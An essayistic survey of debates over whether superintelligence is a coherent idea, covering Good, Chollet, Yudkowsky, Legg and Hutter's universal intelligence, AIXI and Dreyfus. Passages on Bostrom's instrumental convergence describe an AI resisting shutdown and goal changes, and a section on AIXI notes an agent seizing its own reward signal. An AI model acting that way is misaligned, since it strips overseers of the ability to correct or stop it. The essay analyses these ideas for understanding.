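# Is superintelligence an abstraction? Social, historical and materialist critiques of the idea, and the replies

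## What the dispute is about

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some definitions compare it with large organisations instead of individual people, which sets a much higher bar. Mathematicians and computer scientists have defended the idea since the 1960s, and philosophers have objected to the picture of intelligence behind it for about as long. The two sides disagree about when such a system might arrive and, more deeply, about what intelligence is. Defenders think of it as a capacity that a single machine could have in ever larger amounts, while critics think it belongs primarily to societies.

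In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

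Critics reply that nobody has ever designed anything in this way. An engineer who designs a computer chip works with textbooks, design software, measuring instruments, colleagues and a firm that pays for it all. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, made this argument in a 2017 essay. In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quoted, he observed that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has, on its own, designed an intelligence greater than itself. He thought that if superhuman AI comes, civilisation as a whole will have made it, and that the AI will be no more able than a person to make its own successor alone.

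Good's argument is weakest at the phrase "any man". A machine could outdo every individual engineer alive and still fall short of the industry that employs them, in which case Good's premises do not imply an explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk who helped to found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He wrote that it matters little whether one imagines a hundred agents or a single one, so long as the whole behaves coherently, and asked why a machine with a larger and faster brain should not get more done than human civilisation. Good had made part of this point in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), noting that with tight enough communication "it would be a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". Copying can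 therefore close the gap in numbers between one machine and an industry, but it does not obviously supply the factories, instruments and courts of law that an industry also relies on.

Good's machine would depend heavily on human society until its education was complete. The 1962 plan was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then work up to that of a baby, and then to that of a baby Newton. People would educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. In 1965 Good added that the machine would need great facility with ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it quickly, and suspected that natural language might be essential to scientific imagination.

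### The abstract view and the embedded view

The abstract view is that intelligence is a general capacity to achieve goals, which can be defined and improved without reference to any particular society or period of history. Its proponents do not think that minds work in isolation from their environment. When Chollet accused them of picturing a "brain in jar", Yudkowsky replied in the MIRI piece that no major technical writer on the subject had claimed that problem-solving could go on independently of its environment. He argued that people can walk on the Moon and octopuses cannot because human problem-solving covers a much broader class of situations, and that some other system might cover a broader class still. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter have turned this intuition about breadth into a formal measure. The Moon example can also be used against the abstract view, though, because no individual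 has ever got there without a space programme.

The embedded view is a family of views on which intelligence consists of, or depends on, social practice, culture, labour, institutions and material infrastructure. People who hold it need not think that AI will stall. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) hold that human intelligence is "already a collective property, not an individual one". Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. They write that the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than the scribe. Yet they fully expect an intelligence explosion, which they think will come from large mixed societies of people and machines. They reject the idea that it will come from a single self-improving mind.

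Evans and colleagues also offer some evidence from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The steps resembled a discussion in which different perspectives question and correct each other, and amplifying this pattern accounted for some of the models' advantage on hard problems. Nobody had trained for the pattern directly; it grew when developers rewarded base models for accuracy alone. The group concludes that robust reasoning is a social process even within a single mind. That seems too quick. If one network can produce the whole debate by itself, someone who holds the abstract view can fairly say that a society is one way of getting useful disagreement and a single network is another.

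### Three kinds of claim

Arguments for the embedded view contain three sorts of claim that are easy to run together.

The constitutive claim is that intelligence consists in taking part in social practices, so nothing outside them could have it. Similarly, a ball that crosses a line in football counts as a goal only within a game that people play by certain rules. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) comes close to this claim. It follows the economist Douglass North in treating institutions as rules that people devise to structure their dealings with each other, and concludes that a system outside them "lacks a structural dimension of intelligence", the one that makes problem-solving possible on the scale of a civilisation. This is slightly weaker than the constitutive claim, because a system could lack one dimension of intelligence and still have some intelligence.

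The dependence claim is weaker: intelligence needs social and material inputs, and these limit how fast it can grow. A model that designed a better chip in an afternoon would still have to wait for a factory to make it. Chollet argued in this spirit that when one part of a system improves itself, the other parts become bottlenecks. Yudkowsky's best point in the MIRI reply concerns the size of the effect. From "some amount of X is required" one cannot pass to "so much X is required that it slows things down a lot". This is right, and it means that a dependence claim without a quantity attached has very little content. (Economists' growth models are one attempt to supply the quantity.)

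A genealogical claim is about where the idea of superintelligence came from and whose interests it serves. For example, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that the notion of intelligence as pure calculation developed among Cold War nuclear strategists at the RAND Corporation and now helps to justify the valuations of AI companies.

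Any one of these three claims could be true while the other two are false. Intelligence might consist in taking part in social practices, but AI agents might set up their own practices and hold each other to account at machine speed. The constitutive claim would then be true, but the social requirement would not slow them down. If a lone machine could be intelligent, but the supply of chips and electricity set the pace of its improvement, only the dependence claim would hold. It would not matter in either case whether the idea of superintelligence came from arms strategists or from disinterested mathematicians. The genealogical claim has a parallel in physics. Sadi Carnot founded thermodynamics in the 1820s while studying how to get more work out of steam engines, a matter of great commercial and military interest, and the second law holds regardless of that origin.

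Where an idea came from does affect how much it should be trusted. A forecast deserves less weight when the evidence for it is the word of people who profit if others believe it. But the forecast may still be correct, so this is a reason to look for better evidence.

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, doubt that evidence about the technology can do much to settle the dispute. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes the leading debates over AI's future as "subjective, philosophical disagreements" about how technology changes over time. That is roughly fair for the constitutive claim, since no measurement could show whether intelligence consists in social practice. It is too strong for the dependence claim, because people can measure how much faster research goes when machines do more of it and how long a new capability takes to change an industry.

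### From Good to the AI companies

Fisher and Severini trace the idea back further than most accounts do, to 1904, when the American historian Henry Adams drew a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later extended the law to thought itself and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In the 1950s, before Good's work, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke, by a colleague's account, of technological progress approaching a "singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

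Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, wrote in 1983 that the singularity was inevitable. A decade later, in a paper for NASA, he gave three mechanisms that would bring it about: accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion like Good's, and the human desire for competitive advantage. The last was new. Vinge thought people had so much to gain from superintelligent machines that they would stop at nothing to build them first.

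The inventor Ray Kurzweil presented the forecast as a law of history. He argued that any single technology grows fast and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but that each technology builds on the last, so the successive curves add up to steady exponential growth. He put the singularity in the mid-2040s and described it as a fusion of human and machine intelligence.

Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for a first system able to start the cycle of redesign now generally known as recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. By the time of the 2017 MIRI reply, he regarded this cycle as only one part of a wider question about how a system's power grows with more resources and further optimisation. Programs that play the board game Go had just improved very quickly without redesigning themselves.

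Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to general readers and gave it its usual definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Bostrom was also more careful than Vinge or Kurzweil. As Fisher and Severini point out, he had already made the forecast conditional on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible, and had called both conditions likely without calling either certain.

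AI companies have since made superintelligence, or the closely related idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a working aim. AGI means AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks. O'Sullivan quotes Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, on the company's mission "to ensure that AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) benefits all of humanity". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress in 2024 that scientists and engineers at the big technology firms pursue AGI "as an entirely serious goal". Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, speaks of "a country of geniuses in a data center". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses Amodei's phrase for a scenario in which AI drives a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. This is still Good's argument, but with many AIs in place of a single machine.

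### "Rationalist" and "idealist"

Critics often call this line of thinkers rationalist or idealist, and both words are ambiguous.

In philosophy, rationalism is the tradition that trusts reason over experience as a source of knowledge. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accused early AI researchers of rationalism in this sense. In 1963 he was invited to evaluate the work of two AI pioneers, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, and found them relying on old philosophical doctrines, including Descartes' mental representations and Kant's claim that concepts are rules. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) says that researchers were "turning rationalist philosophy into a research program" without realising it. His target was symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules for a computer to manipulate. He and his brother Stuart contrasted it with a rival school that modelled the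 brain and relied on learning and statistics, and called only the symbolic school an heir to rationalism. Today's systems descend from the rival school, so the charge of rationalism does not apply to them as it stands, though other parts of Hubert Dreyfus's criticism may.

The other rationalists are an online community that formed around LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. They use the word for good reasoning in general, including reasoning from evidence. *Rationalist*, an entry in the forum's old wiki, says that "rationalists are actually empiricists". O'Sullivan uses the word for this group and also accuses it of "extreme rationalism", the belief that pure logic, without empirical constraint or social context, can reveal fundamental truths about technology. The accusation could still be true, because people can profess empiricism and still prefer thought experiments to data.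 But the group's name is not evidence that they do, so the accusation needs other support.

"Idealist" has three senses. In the Marxist sense, an idealist thinks ideas drive history and neglects the labour and material production that sustain them. Critics in the Marxist tradition mean this when they object to stories in which intelligence alone transforms the world. O'Sullivan similarly argues that the prediction of superintelligence shapes the future because it attracts money.

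German idealism, by contrast, is the philosophy that runs from Kant to Hegel. For Hegel, history is the process by which mind comes to know itself. Critics who find this view hidden in the literature on superintelligence have a fair case against Kurzweil and a much weaker one against Good. Fisher and Severini report that Kurzweil extends the law of accelerating progress back to the Big Bang, treats enduring patterns as the ultimate reality behind changing matter, and calls the singularity our "destiny". They suspect that a milder belief in history's direction is also present in Bostrom's book.

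The third sense is idealisation, which involves no metaphysics. Scientists idealise when they study a frictionless plane, and theorists of intelligence do so when they study Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that covers every pattern a computer could generate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky calls this method "extremely general but utterly intractable", meaning that nobody can run it. The objection is that results about such an ideal may not hold for a machine with limited memory and electricity.

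### How developers train current models

Several of the later arguments depend on how AI companies make their systems. The central component is a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers first train it on an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, adjusting the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. Later they use reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of text that earn a reward. Some rewards come from people's ratings of the model's answers. Others come from automatic checks, such as whether it solves a mathematics problem with a known answer or writes code that passes its tests. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits rewards from automatic checks with much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics.

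Evans and colleagues emphasise the first stage, and describe every number in the model as "a compressed residue of communicative exchange". Holders of the abstract view can point to the second, where the model no longer needs a human example to copy. Their favourite precedent is Go. The program AlphaGo started from a vast store of recorded human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero used none, and rose far above the human level in three days of play against itself. However, much of science lacks the fixed rules and definite winner that Go has. Salvaggio objects on these grounds that progress on tasks a program can grade does not establish progress on the rest of AI research.

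An AI agent is a model that software runs in a loop with tools. The model issues a command, such as a web search or an instruction to run some code, receives the result and issues another, until it reaches a goal or stops without reaching it. An agent can also start copies of itself, assign them parts of the task and combine what they produce. This makes it harder to say what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is, a question Salvaggio raises. It was one machine in Good's argument, but in a present-day AI company it would have to include the model, its copies and the programs that grade their work. On the embedded view, it would also have to include the staff and the power supply.

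## The case for intelligence as a general capacity

People who hold the abstract view deliberately leave the staff and the power supply out of their definition of intelligence. They want a measure that applies equally to a dog, a robot and a person, so it cannot depend on anything that only people have.

Animal psychologists already know how hard it is to compare intelligence across species. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so a visual test will underrate them. Experimenters can't tell a rat what the task is, so they have to guide it with food. Measuring success by number of offspring would make bacteria the most intelligent life on Earth. IQ scores don't help, because they only rank a person relative to other people.

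Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and concluded from their common features that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The range matters. If the rules of chess changed, the former world champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer built for the game, would be useless until engineers reworked it.

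### Universal intelligence, term by term

In Legg and Hutter's formal version, the environment repeatedly sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds each time with an action. In one of their examples, the agent repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and earns a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. With biased coins, it may be better to guess zero or two, and a good learner will notice this after a while. The reward serves the same purpose as the rat's food. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns reward differs between environments, so the same set-up covers any goal.

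The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in it, which may not exceed 1. E is the set of all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a computer could in principle calculate. These include coin games, chess and, as far as anyone knows, the physical universe.

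K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short loop can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a very high K, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. An environment's weight is 2 to the power of minus K, so each extra bit halves it. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that needs 20 bits about a millionth.

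Some weighting of this kind is unavoidable, since nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, where k is a number's position in the series, also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth, which would be a wrong answer on an IQ test.

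They want to reward this kind of reasoning even when it fails. Imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth round yes is the obvious answer, but this questioner will shoot anyone who gives it in that round. A player who missed the pattern might say no and live. The formula still gives the sensible player a higher score on average, because worlds in which yes keeps earning the note are simpler and count for more.

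Legg and Hutter also use the weights to answer an objection from the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method beats any other on average over all possible problems if every problem counts equally. They reply that problems do not count equally in their measure. This is correct, but it means that general intelligence is possible only because of the weights, so much depends on whether they are the right ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting them.

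The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, and it also outscores Deep Blue, whose skill at chess adds very little to its score. Agents that remember more or plan further ahead score higher still.

Legg and Hutter do not know where people would rank on their measure. They suggest that a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. This possibility is a problem for Yudkowsky's argument that people reached the Moon because they have so much general intelligence, since they should then score well on a measure of it. If they would not, their success must owe a lot to something else, and accumulated culture is an obvious candidate.

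Experiments cannot easily settle the matter, because no program can compute K exactly. Legg and Hutter suggested testing the agent in randomly generated environments and taking a weighted average of the results. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) tried to turn the definition into a practical test based on this approach.

### AIXI, the highest scorer

Hutter had earlier defined an agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score. It starts by treating each computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, with a weight of 2 to the power of minus K. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted the observation well. It then calculates the reward that every possible course of action would bring under each hypothesis, and takes the first step of the course with the highest weighted average. AIXI explores without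 a separate instruction, because an action that reveals which hypothesis is true tends to increase later reward.

No agent has a higher weighted average performance across environments than AIXI, and Legg and Hutter define the upper limit of intelligence as this maximum average. A specialized agent can still outperform AIXI in the environment it is built for.

Nobody can build AIXI, because K is uncomputable and, even if it were not, searching all possible futures would take an impossible amount of computing. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, compares the theory to thermodynamics, which does not tell an engineer how to build a modern combustion engine. The report also connects AIXI to present-day AI, arguing that training a large network to predict text is a limited version of AIXI's method of prediction, and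 that software that uses those predictions to plan would supply the rest of AIXI. It calls these arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

Programs that approximate AIXI exist, and they improve with more computing power. In the brute-force versions, each equal gain requires far more computing power than the last. So the theory describes a scale on which the human level has no special place, but it gives very little indication of how hard it is to reach higher levels.

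### Intelligence without human motives

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses a similar idea of intelligence to argue that a very capable mind need not care about anything that people care about. He describes a space of all possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but they are close neighbours in this space because their brains were nearly identical, whereas an AI could be almost anywhere in it.

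Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. There are minor exceptions. A very simple system cannot hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

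Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which makes the thesis much easier to defend. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future suffering in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still plan as well as anyone. Bostrom can even allow that a fully rational agent would recognise moral truths and act on them, because the thesis is about skill and not about rationality in this sense.

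A critic might object that the thesis is true by definition, because a definition of intelligence that leaves out goals allows them to vary. The objection has some force, but Bostrom also makes the substantive claim that a system with bizarre goals could be powerful enough to matter. If so, it could be dangerous whether or not we call it intelligent.

The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that many different final goals call for the same intermediate ones. An agent can do more for its goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its final goals, because it would then no longer pursue the present ones. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) lists three more intermediate goals that Bostrom has proposed: better cognition, better technology and more resources.

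Bostrom avoids calling these "drives". He points out that filing a tax return helps people with all sorts of goals stay out of trouble, but nobody would say that humans have a drive to do it. The example supports the embedded view, perhaps more than he intended. A tax return is only useful in a society with a tax authority, so which goals converge depends partly on the institutions around the agent. Bostrom also allows for this, noting that an agent might deliberately adopt keeping its promises as a final goal because others would not deal with it otherwise.

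Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, similarly divide the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They conclude, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. In an online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster in a wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but all of them turn other kinds of energy into motion. Likewise, they count anything that does the work of predicting and steering as intelligent.

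Predictions have an objective standard. A forecaster paid in proportion to the probability they gave the actual outcome would do best by claiming certainty about whichever outcome seemed most likely. If pay depended on the logarithm of that probability instead, the forecaster would do best by reporting their real beliefs, and AI developers use this rule to train their models to predict. Good predictors with the same information tend to agree because they are predicting the same world. Steering toward a goal has no such standard, because equally skilled agents can have opposing goals, as generals on opposite sides of a war do. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore argue that making a system more capable will improve its predictions but will not by itself give it the goal its makers want.

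Their example of a good predictor is the stock market, which forecasts share prices far better than nearly any individual. This is a strange example for a view that is supposed to ignore society, because the market's accuracy comes from thousands of people who can get rich by correcting its mistakes. But a definition of intelligence based only on the work done applies to a market as readily as to a brain. Evans and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the Sumerian accounting system. The abstract view is therefore consistent with societies being intelligent, but not with the claim that intelligence has to come from a society.

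Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to understanding. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. John Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing any Chinese. Both cases are meant to show that a system can behave intelligently without understanding anything. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding affects performance in any environment, their measure already accounts for it. If it makes no difference in any, they do not see why someone building machines should worry about it, or even how one would define it.

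### Superintelligence measured against ten thousand experts

Genewein and colleagues avoid the weakness in Good's phrase "any man" by setting a much higher standard for superintelligence. They define AGI as roughly as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, across virtually all domains of human activity. It should also need a tenth of the time or less. A system of millions of copies may count as one superintelligence.

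The experts in this comparison have to use the technology and culture of 2010. Genewein and colleagues include the date because people become more capable as their tools and textbooks improve, so the standard for human performance would otherwise keep changing. Without a date, the experts could, in the extreme case, win by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues therefore concede a good deal to the embedded view, since they could not specify how capable people are without naming a year.

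They think machines could pass this bar because digital systems have advantages that grow with computing power:

- Today's language models can take in several books in seconds, and faster hardware can speed up a system's thinking as well as its reading.
- A machine's working memory can be far larger than a person's.
- The same program can move from one computer to another, including a better one.
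- Engineers can copy a system along with everything it has learned, run as many copies as they need and stop them later without losing anything.
- Copies can share experience directly. Identical ones can even pool the adjustments that learning makes to their internal numbers.

The last two are the abstract view's best answer to Chollet's objection that civilisation, not the individual brain, designs things. A surgeon takes years to train a successor, who then knows only part of what the surgeon knew. If people owe their abilities to knowledge passed from one person to another, machines that can pass it on completely and at once should do better. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that such machines' culture would eventually develop much faster than human culture.

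This argument has some weak points. A thousand copies of a system have the same blind spots as the original. Records of what one agent did are sometimes not enough to teach another how to act. The limits on how much people can communicate to each other may have been useful, because they force people to compress what they know into concepts. It is an open question whether machines trained on human concepts can form equally good new ones. Genewein and colleagues discuss this as a possible "abstraction barrier".

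They also say that a superintelligence would not be omniscient or omnipotent. Signals cannot travel faster than light, moving matter takes time and energy, and an experiment on a living body can go no faster than the body's own processes unless someone can simulate them accurately enough.

### The choice of reference machine

The most damaging criticism of universal intelligence concerns K and has come partly from Hutter. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure it on a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program, but infinitely many such machines exist and the formula does not specify which one to use.

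Suppose that there are only three environments, and that two agents earn the following rewards in them.

| Environment | K on machine M | K on machine N | Reward of agent A | Reward of agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

On machine M, the weights are 1/4, 1/32 and 1/64. Agent A scores 0.225 + 0.003 + 0.002, or 0.230, and agent B scores 0.125 + 0.028 + 0.014, or 0.167. So A is more intelligent by this measure, although B does far better in two of the three environments. On machine N, the weights are 1/32, 1/4 and 1/8, and the same two agents score 0.066 and 0.353, which makes B the more intelligent.

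By a well-known theorem, switching reference machines changes K by at most a constant, because any machine can imitate any other with a fixed translation program. The ranking can still reverse within this limit. In the example, no K in the table changes by more than 3 bits, so no weight changes by more than a factor of 8, but that is enough to reverse the order.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a bad choice of reference machine can make AIXI follow any computable rule of behaviour, such as never doing anything. The machine they construct gives a very large weight to worlds in which the first departure from the rule brings zero reward forever after. AIXI then follows the rule as long as it expects doing so to bring more than some tiny reward. Because it never departs from the rule, it never learns that the punishment isn't real. Leike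 and Hutter call this weighting a "dogmatic prior".

It follows that some versions of AIXI score close to the lowest possible value on another machine's scale. Likewise, any computable policy, even one of doing nothing, scores close to the highest possible value on some machine's scale.

Pure prediction does not have this problem. A predictor with a bad reference machine makes only a limited number of extra mistakes, because it keeps receiving observations whatever it predicts. An agent has to act to learn, and a bad starting assumption can stop it from ever taking the action that would correct that assumption.

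Leike and Hutter also show that no policy is better than any other if the weights are dropped and one agent counts as more intelligent than another only when it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For any policy and any rival that behaves differently, they can construct an environment that rewards the policy and punishes the rival from the first point at which the two differ.

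The obvious reply is that these reference machines are contrived. In 2007 Legg and Hutter admitted that the choice of machine could change the ranking of agents, but expected that switching between simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents. They may well be right, but nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. One attempt looked for machines that others can easily imitate by searching for a stable distribution over all machines, but no such distribution exists. Leike and Hutter, who call AIXI a "relative theory" of intelligence, point out that requiring short translation programs to and from a standard machine still leaves the standard to be chosen.

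Genewein and colleagues suggest a more practical remedy, collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training on it. They also say that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the measure to tasks of present and future human interest. This seems sensible, but somebody has to decide what is interesting, so the weights come from human concerns, as they do in an IQ test.

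I don't think this refutes the abstract view. Leike and Hutter don't say it does either, and they think AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI.

The result counts mainly against the claim that intelligence can be defined without referring to any society. An agent could still be very good at nearly everything people care about, which is all a forecaster needs, although that standard depends on people.

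### An agent outside its own world

Another objection is that AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so none of its hypotheses can include AIXI. It reasons as if it were outside the world, observing it and sending in instructions. It cannot represent its own hardware as part of the world, or the possibility that the world contains a second AIXI.

Legg and Hutter noticed a related problem with reward. In their set-up the environment provides the reward, but a real machine's reward signal is stored somewhere in the physical world, where the machine might gain access to it. An agent with complete control over its reward could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs.

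Genewein and colleagues reply that Meulemans and colleagues extended the theory in 2025, so that the agent can reason about environments that contain it and other universal agents. Such an agent is usually called "embedded", which here means only that it is physically part of its environment. A simpler reply is that the paradox arises because AIXI is uncomputable, whereas every real AI system is an ordinary program that can represent the computer it runs on. It cannot have a complete model of a world that includes itself, so it will have to simplify, as people do.

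### A society that adapts

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter, wrongly treat the world as a fixed source of feedback, because people, institutions and other programs change their behaviour in response to any deployed system.

In one imagined scenario, set on a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027, competing AI reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms react to the apparent demand. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables and hundreds of people cannot get dinner, although every system has done what its designers asked.

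In the standard mathematical model, the probability of the next state of the world depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Trivedi and colleagues add a dependence on the agent's whole policy, because others observe the policy and adapt to it. They call a system *self-undermining* when a change that improves its results on historical data worsens its results after deployment. This happens if other actors' responses hurt the system more than the change directly helps it. The proof is little more than adding up those two effects, so the interesting question is how large the responses are in practice. Trivedi and colleagues cite some real cases, such as pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating.

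A defender of the abstract view will say that a sufficiently capable system could predict the responses too. Trivedi and colleagues answer that decades of increasingly sophisticated modelling have not produced reliable long-range forecasts of financial markets, because traders act on the forecasts. A system that models people who are modelling it has to stop the regress at some point. This is a good argument about competitors of similar ability, but it is weaker against a system far ahead of everyone else, which is the case in dispute.

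They also argue that even perfect prediction would not be enough. Courts, markets and elections work only while people accept them as legitimate, and people expect to be able to challenge decisions that affect them. A machine that imposed the right answer would deny them that chance. This argument applies however intelligent the machine is.

Genewein and colleagues respond that the set of all computable tasks includes cooperative ones and ones in which the environment keeps changing, so a high universal intelligence score does not in principle lead to solipsism. They agree that avoiding it in practice is an important problem. (Joel Leibo is an author of both papers, so the two groups are hardly opposing camps.)

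Genewein and colleagues are right about the formula itself. Legg and Hutter's environments receive every action the agent takes and can respond to it in any computable way. They only lack a way to respond to the agent's program before it has acted, as a regulator does by reading the code. The criticism applies much better to how companies build AI, because they use fixed collections of text, frozen reward models, and benchmarks that never react to the system they test.

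### What the view predicts

If intelligence is a general capacity, a system that gets better at one kind of hard problem should also get better at others it has not practised. Deep Blue's skill at chess did not transfer in this way. Genewein and colleagues expect real systems to have jagged profiles, far above people at some tasks and below them at others, which makes the prediction harder to test. But if every new skill needed its own large training effort, it would be hard to keep calling intelligence one capacity.

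The view also predicts that there is no ceiling near the human level. The formula gives that level no special status, and the advantages of digital systems grow with computing power. Genewein and colleagues think a plateau near the human level is unlikely, at least for large groups of AI systems.

Benthall raised a doubt about this from within the same Bayesian framework. A predictor can improve its calculations only until they are exact, and its speed only up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions without evidence. To improve further, it needs new data and new machines from the outside world. This mathematical version of the dependence claim is sound, but it doesn't show how far present systems are from those limits, which could be very far.

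Finally, capability should grow faster than institutions can adjust. Genewein and colleagues suggest there may be a series of upheavals across science and technology rather than a single step when AGI arrives. Trivedi and colleagues agree that the speeds differ, and say that a developer can change a model in days, while new skills, laws and customs take weeks to years. Slow institutions are therefore not evidence for either side. It would count against the abstract view if very capable systems were available but changed little until firms, professions and courts had reorganised around them.

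## The case that understanding is a social practice

Legg and Hutter left understanding out of their definition of intelligence because they saw no reason to care about it unless it affected performance. The philosophers and sociologists behind the constitutive claim, that intelligence consists in taking part in social practices, mostly assumed that understanding affected performance a great deal. They expected machines with no part in human life to fail at ordinary things such as holding a conversation, and several said so in print. Machines can now hold a conversation, but only some of the arguments for the constitutive claim depended on those forecasts.

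### Skill and relevance

Learner drivers change gear at the speed their instructor told them. After a few years they do it without thinking about speed. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that experts no longer apply rules, even quickly, but respond to a situation by its likeness to thousands of earlier ones. The brothers tested this by having Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. Conscious calculation can't have contributed much, although Kaplan's brain may have been calculating a great deal unconsciously.

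This was a problem for programmers who hoped to interview experts, write down their rules and run them on a computer. Hubert Dreyfus had another argument, about relevance, which applied even if the rules existed. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its past results and its jockey. But Dreyfus pointed out in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that other facts might matter too, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's recent fight with the owner. Nobody can list every such fact in advance, and a program that had the list would still need to find the few that matter for a given race.

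Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, proposed giving programs "frames", bundles of the facts that normally matter in a given situation, such as a birthday party. Dreyfus replied in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that a program would need a second frame to recognise which frame applied, a third to choose the second, and so on. He argued that people avoid this regress because they are always already in a situation, within what the philosopher Martin Heidegger called a world, where hammers are for driving nails, nails are for building houses, and houses are for sheltering people.

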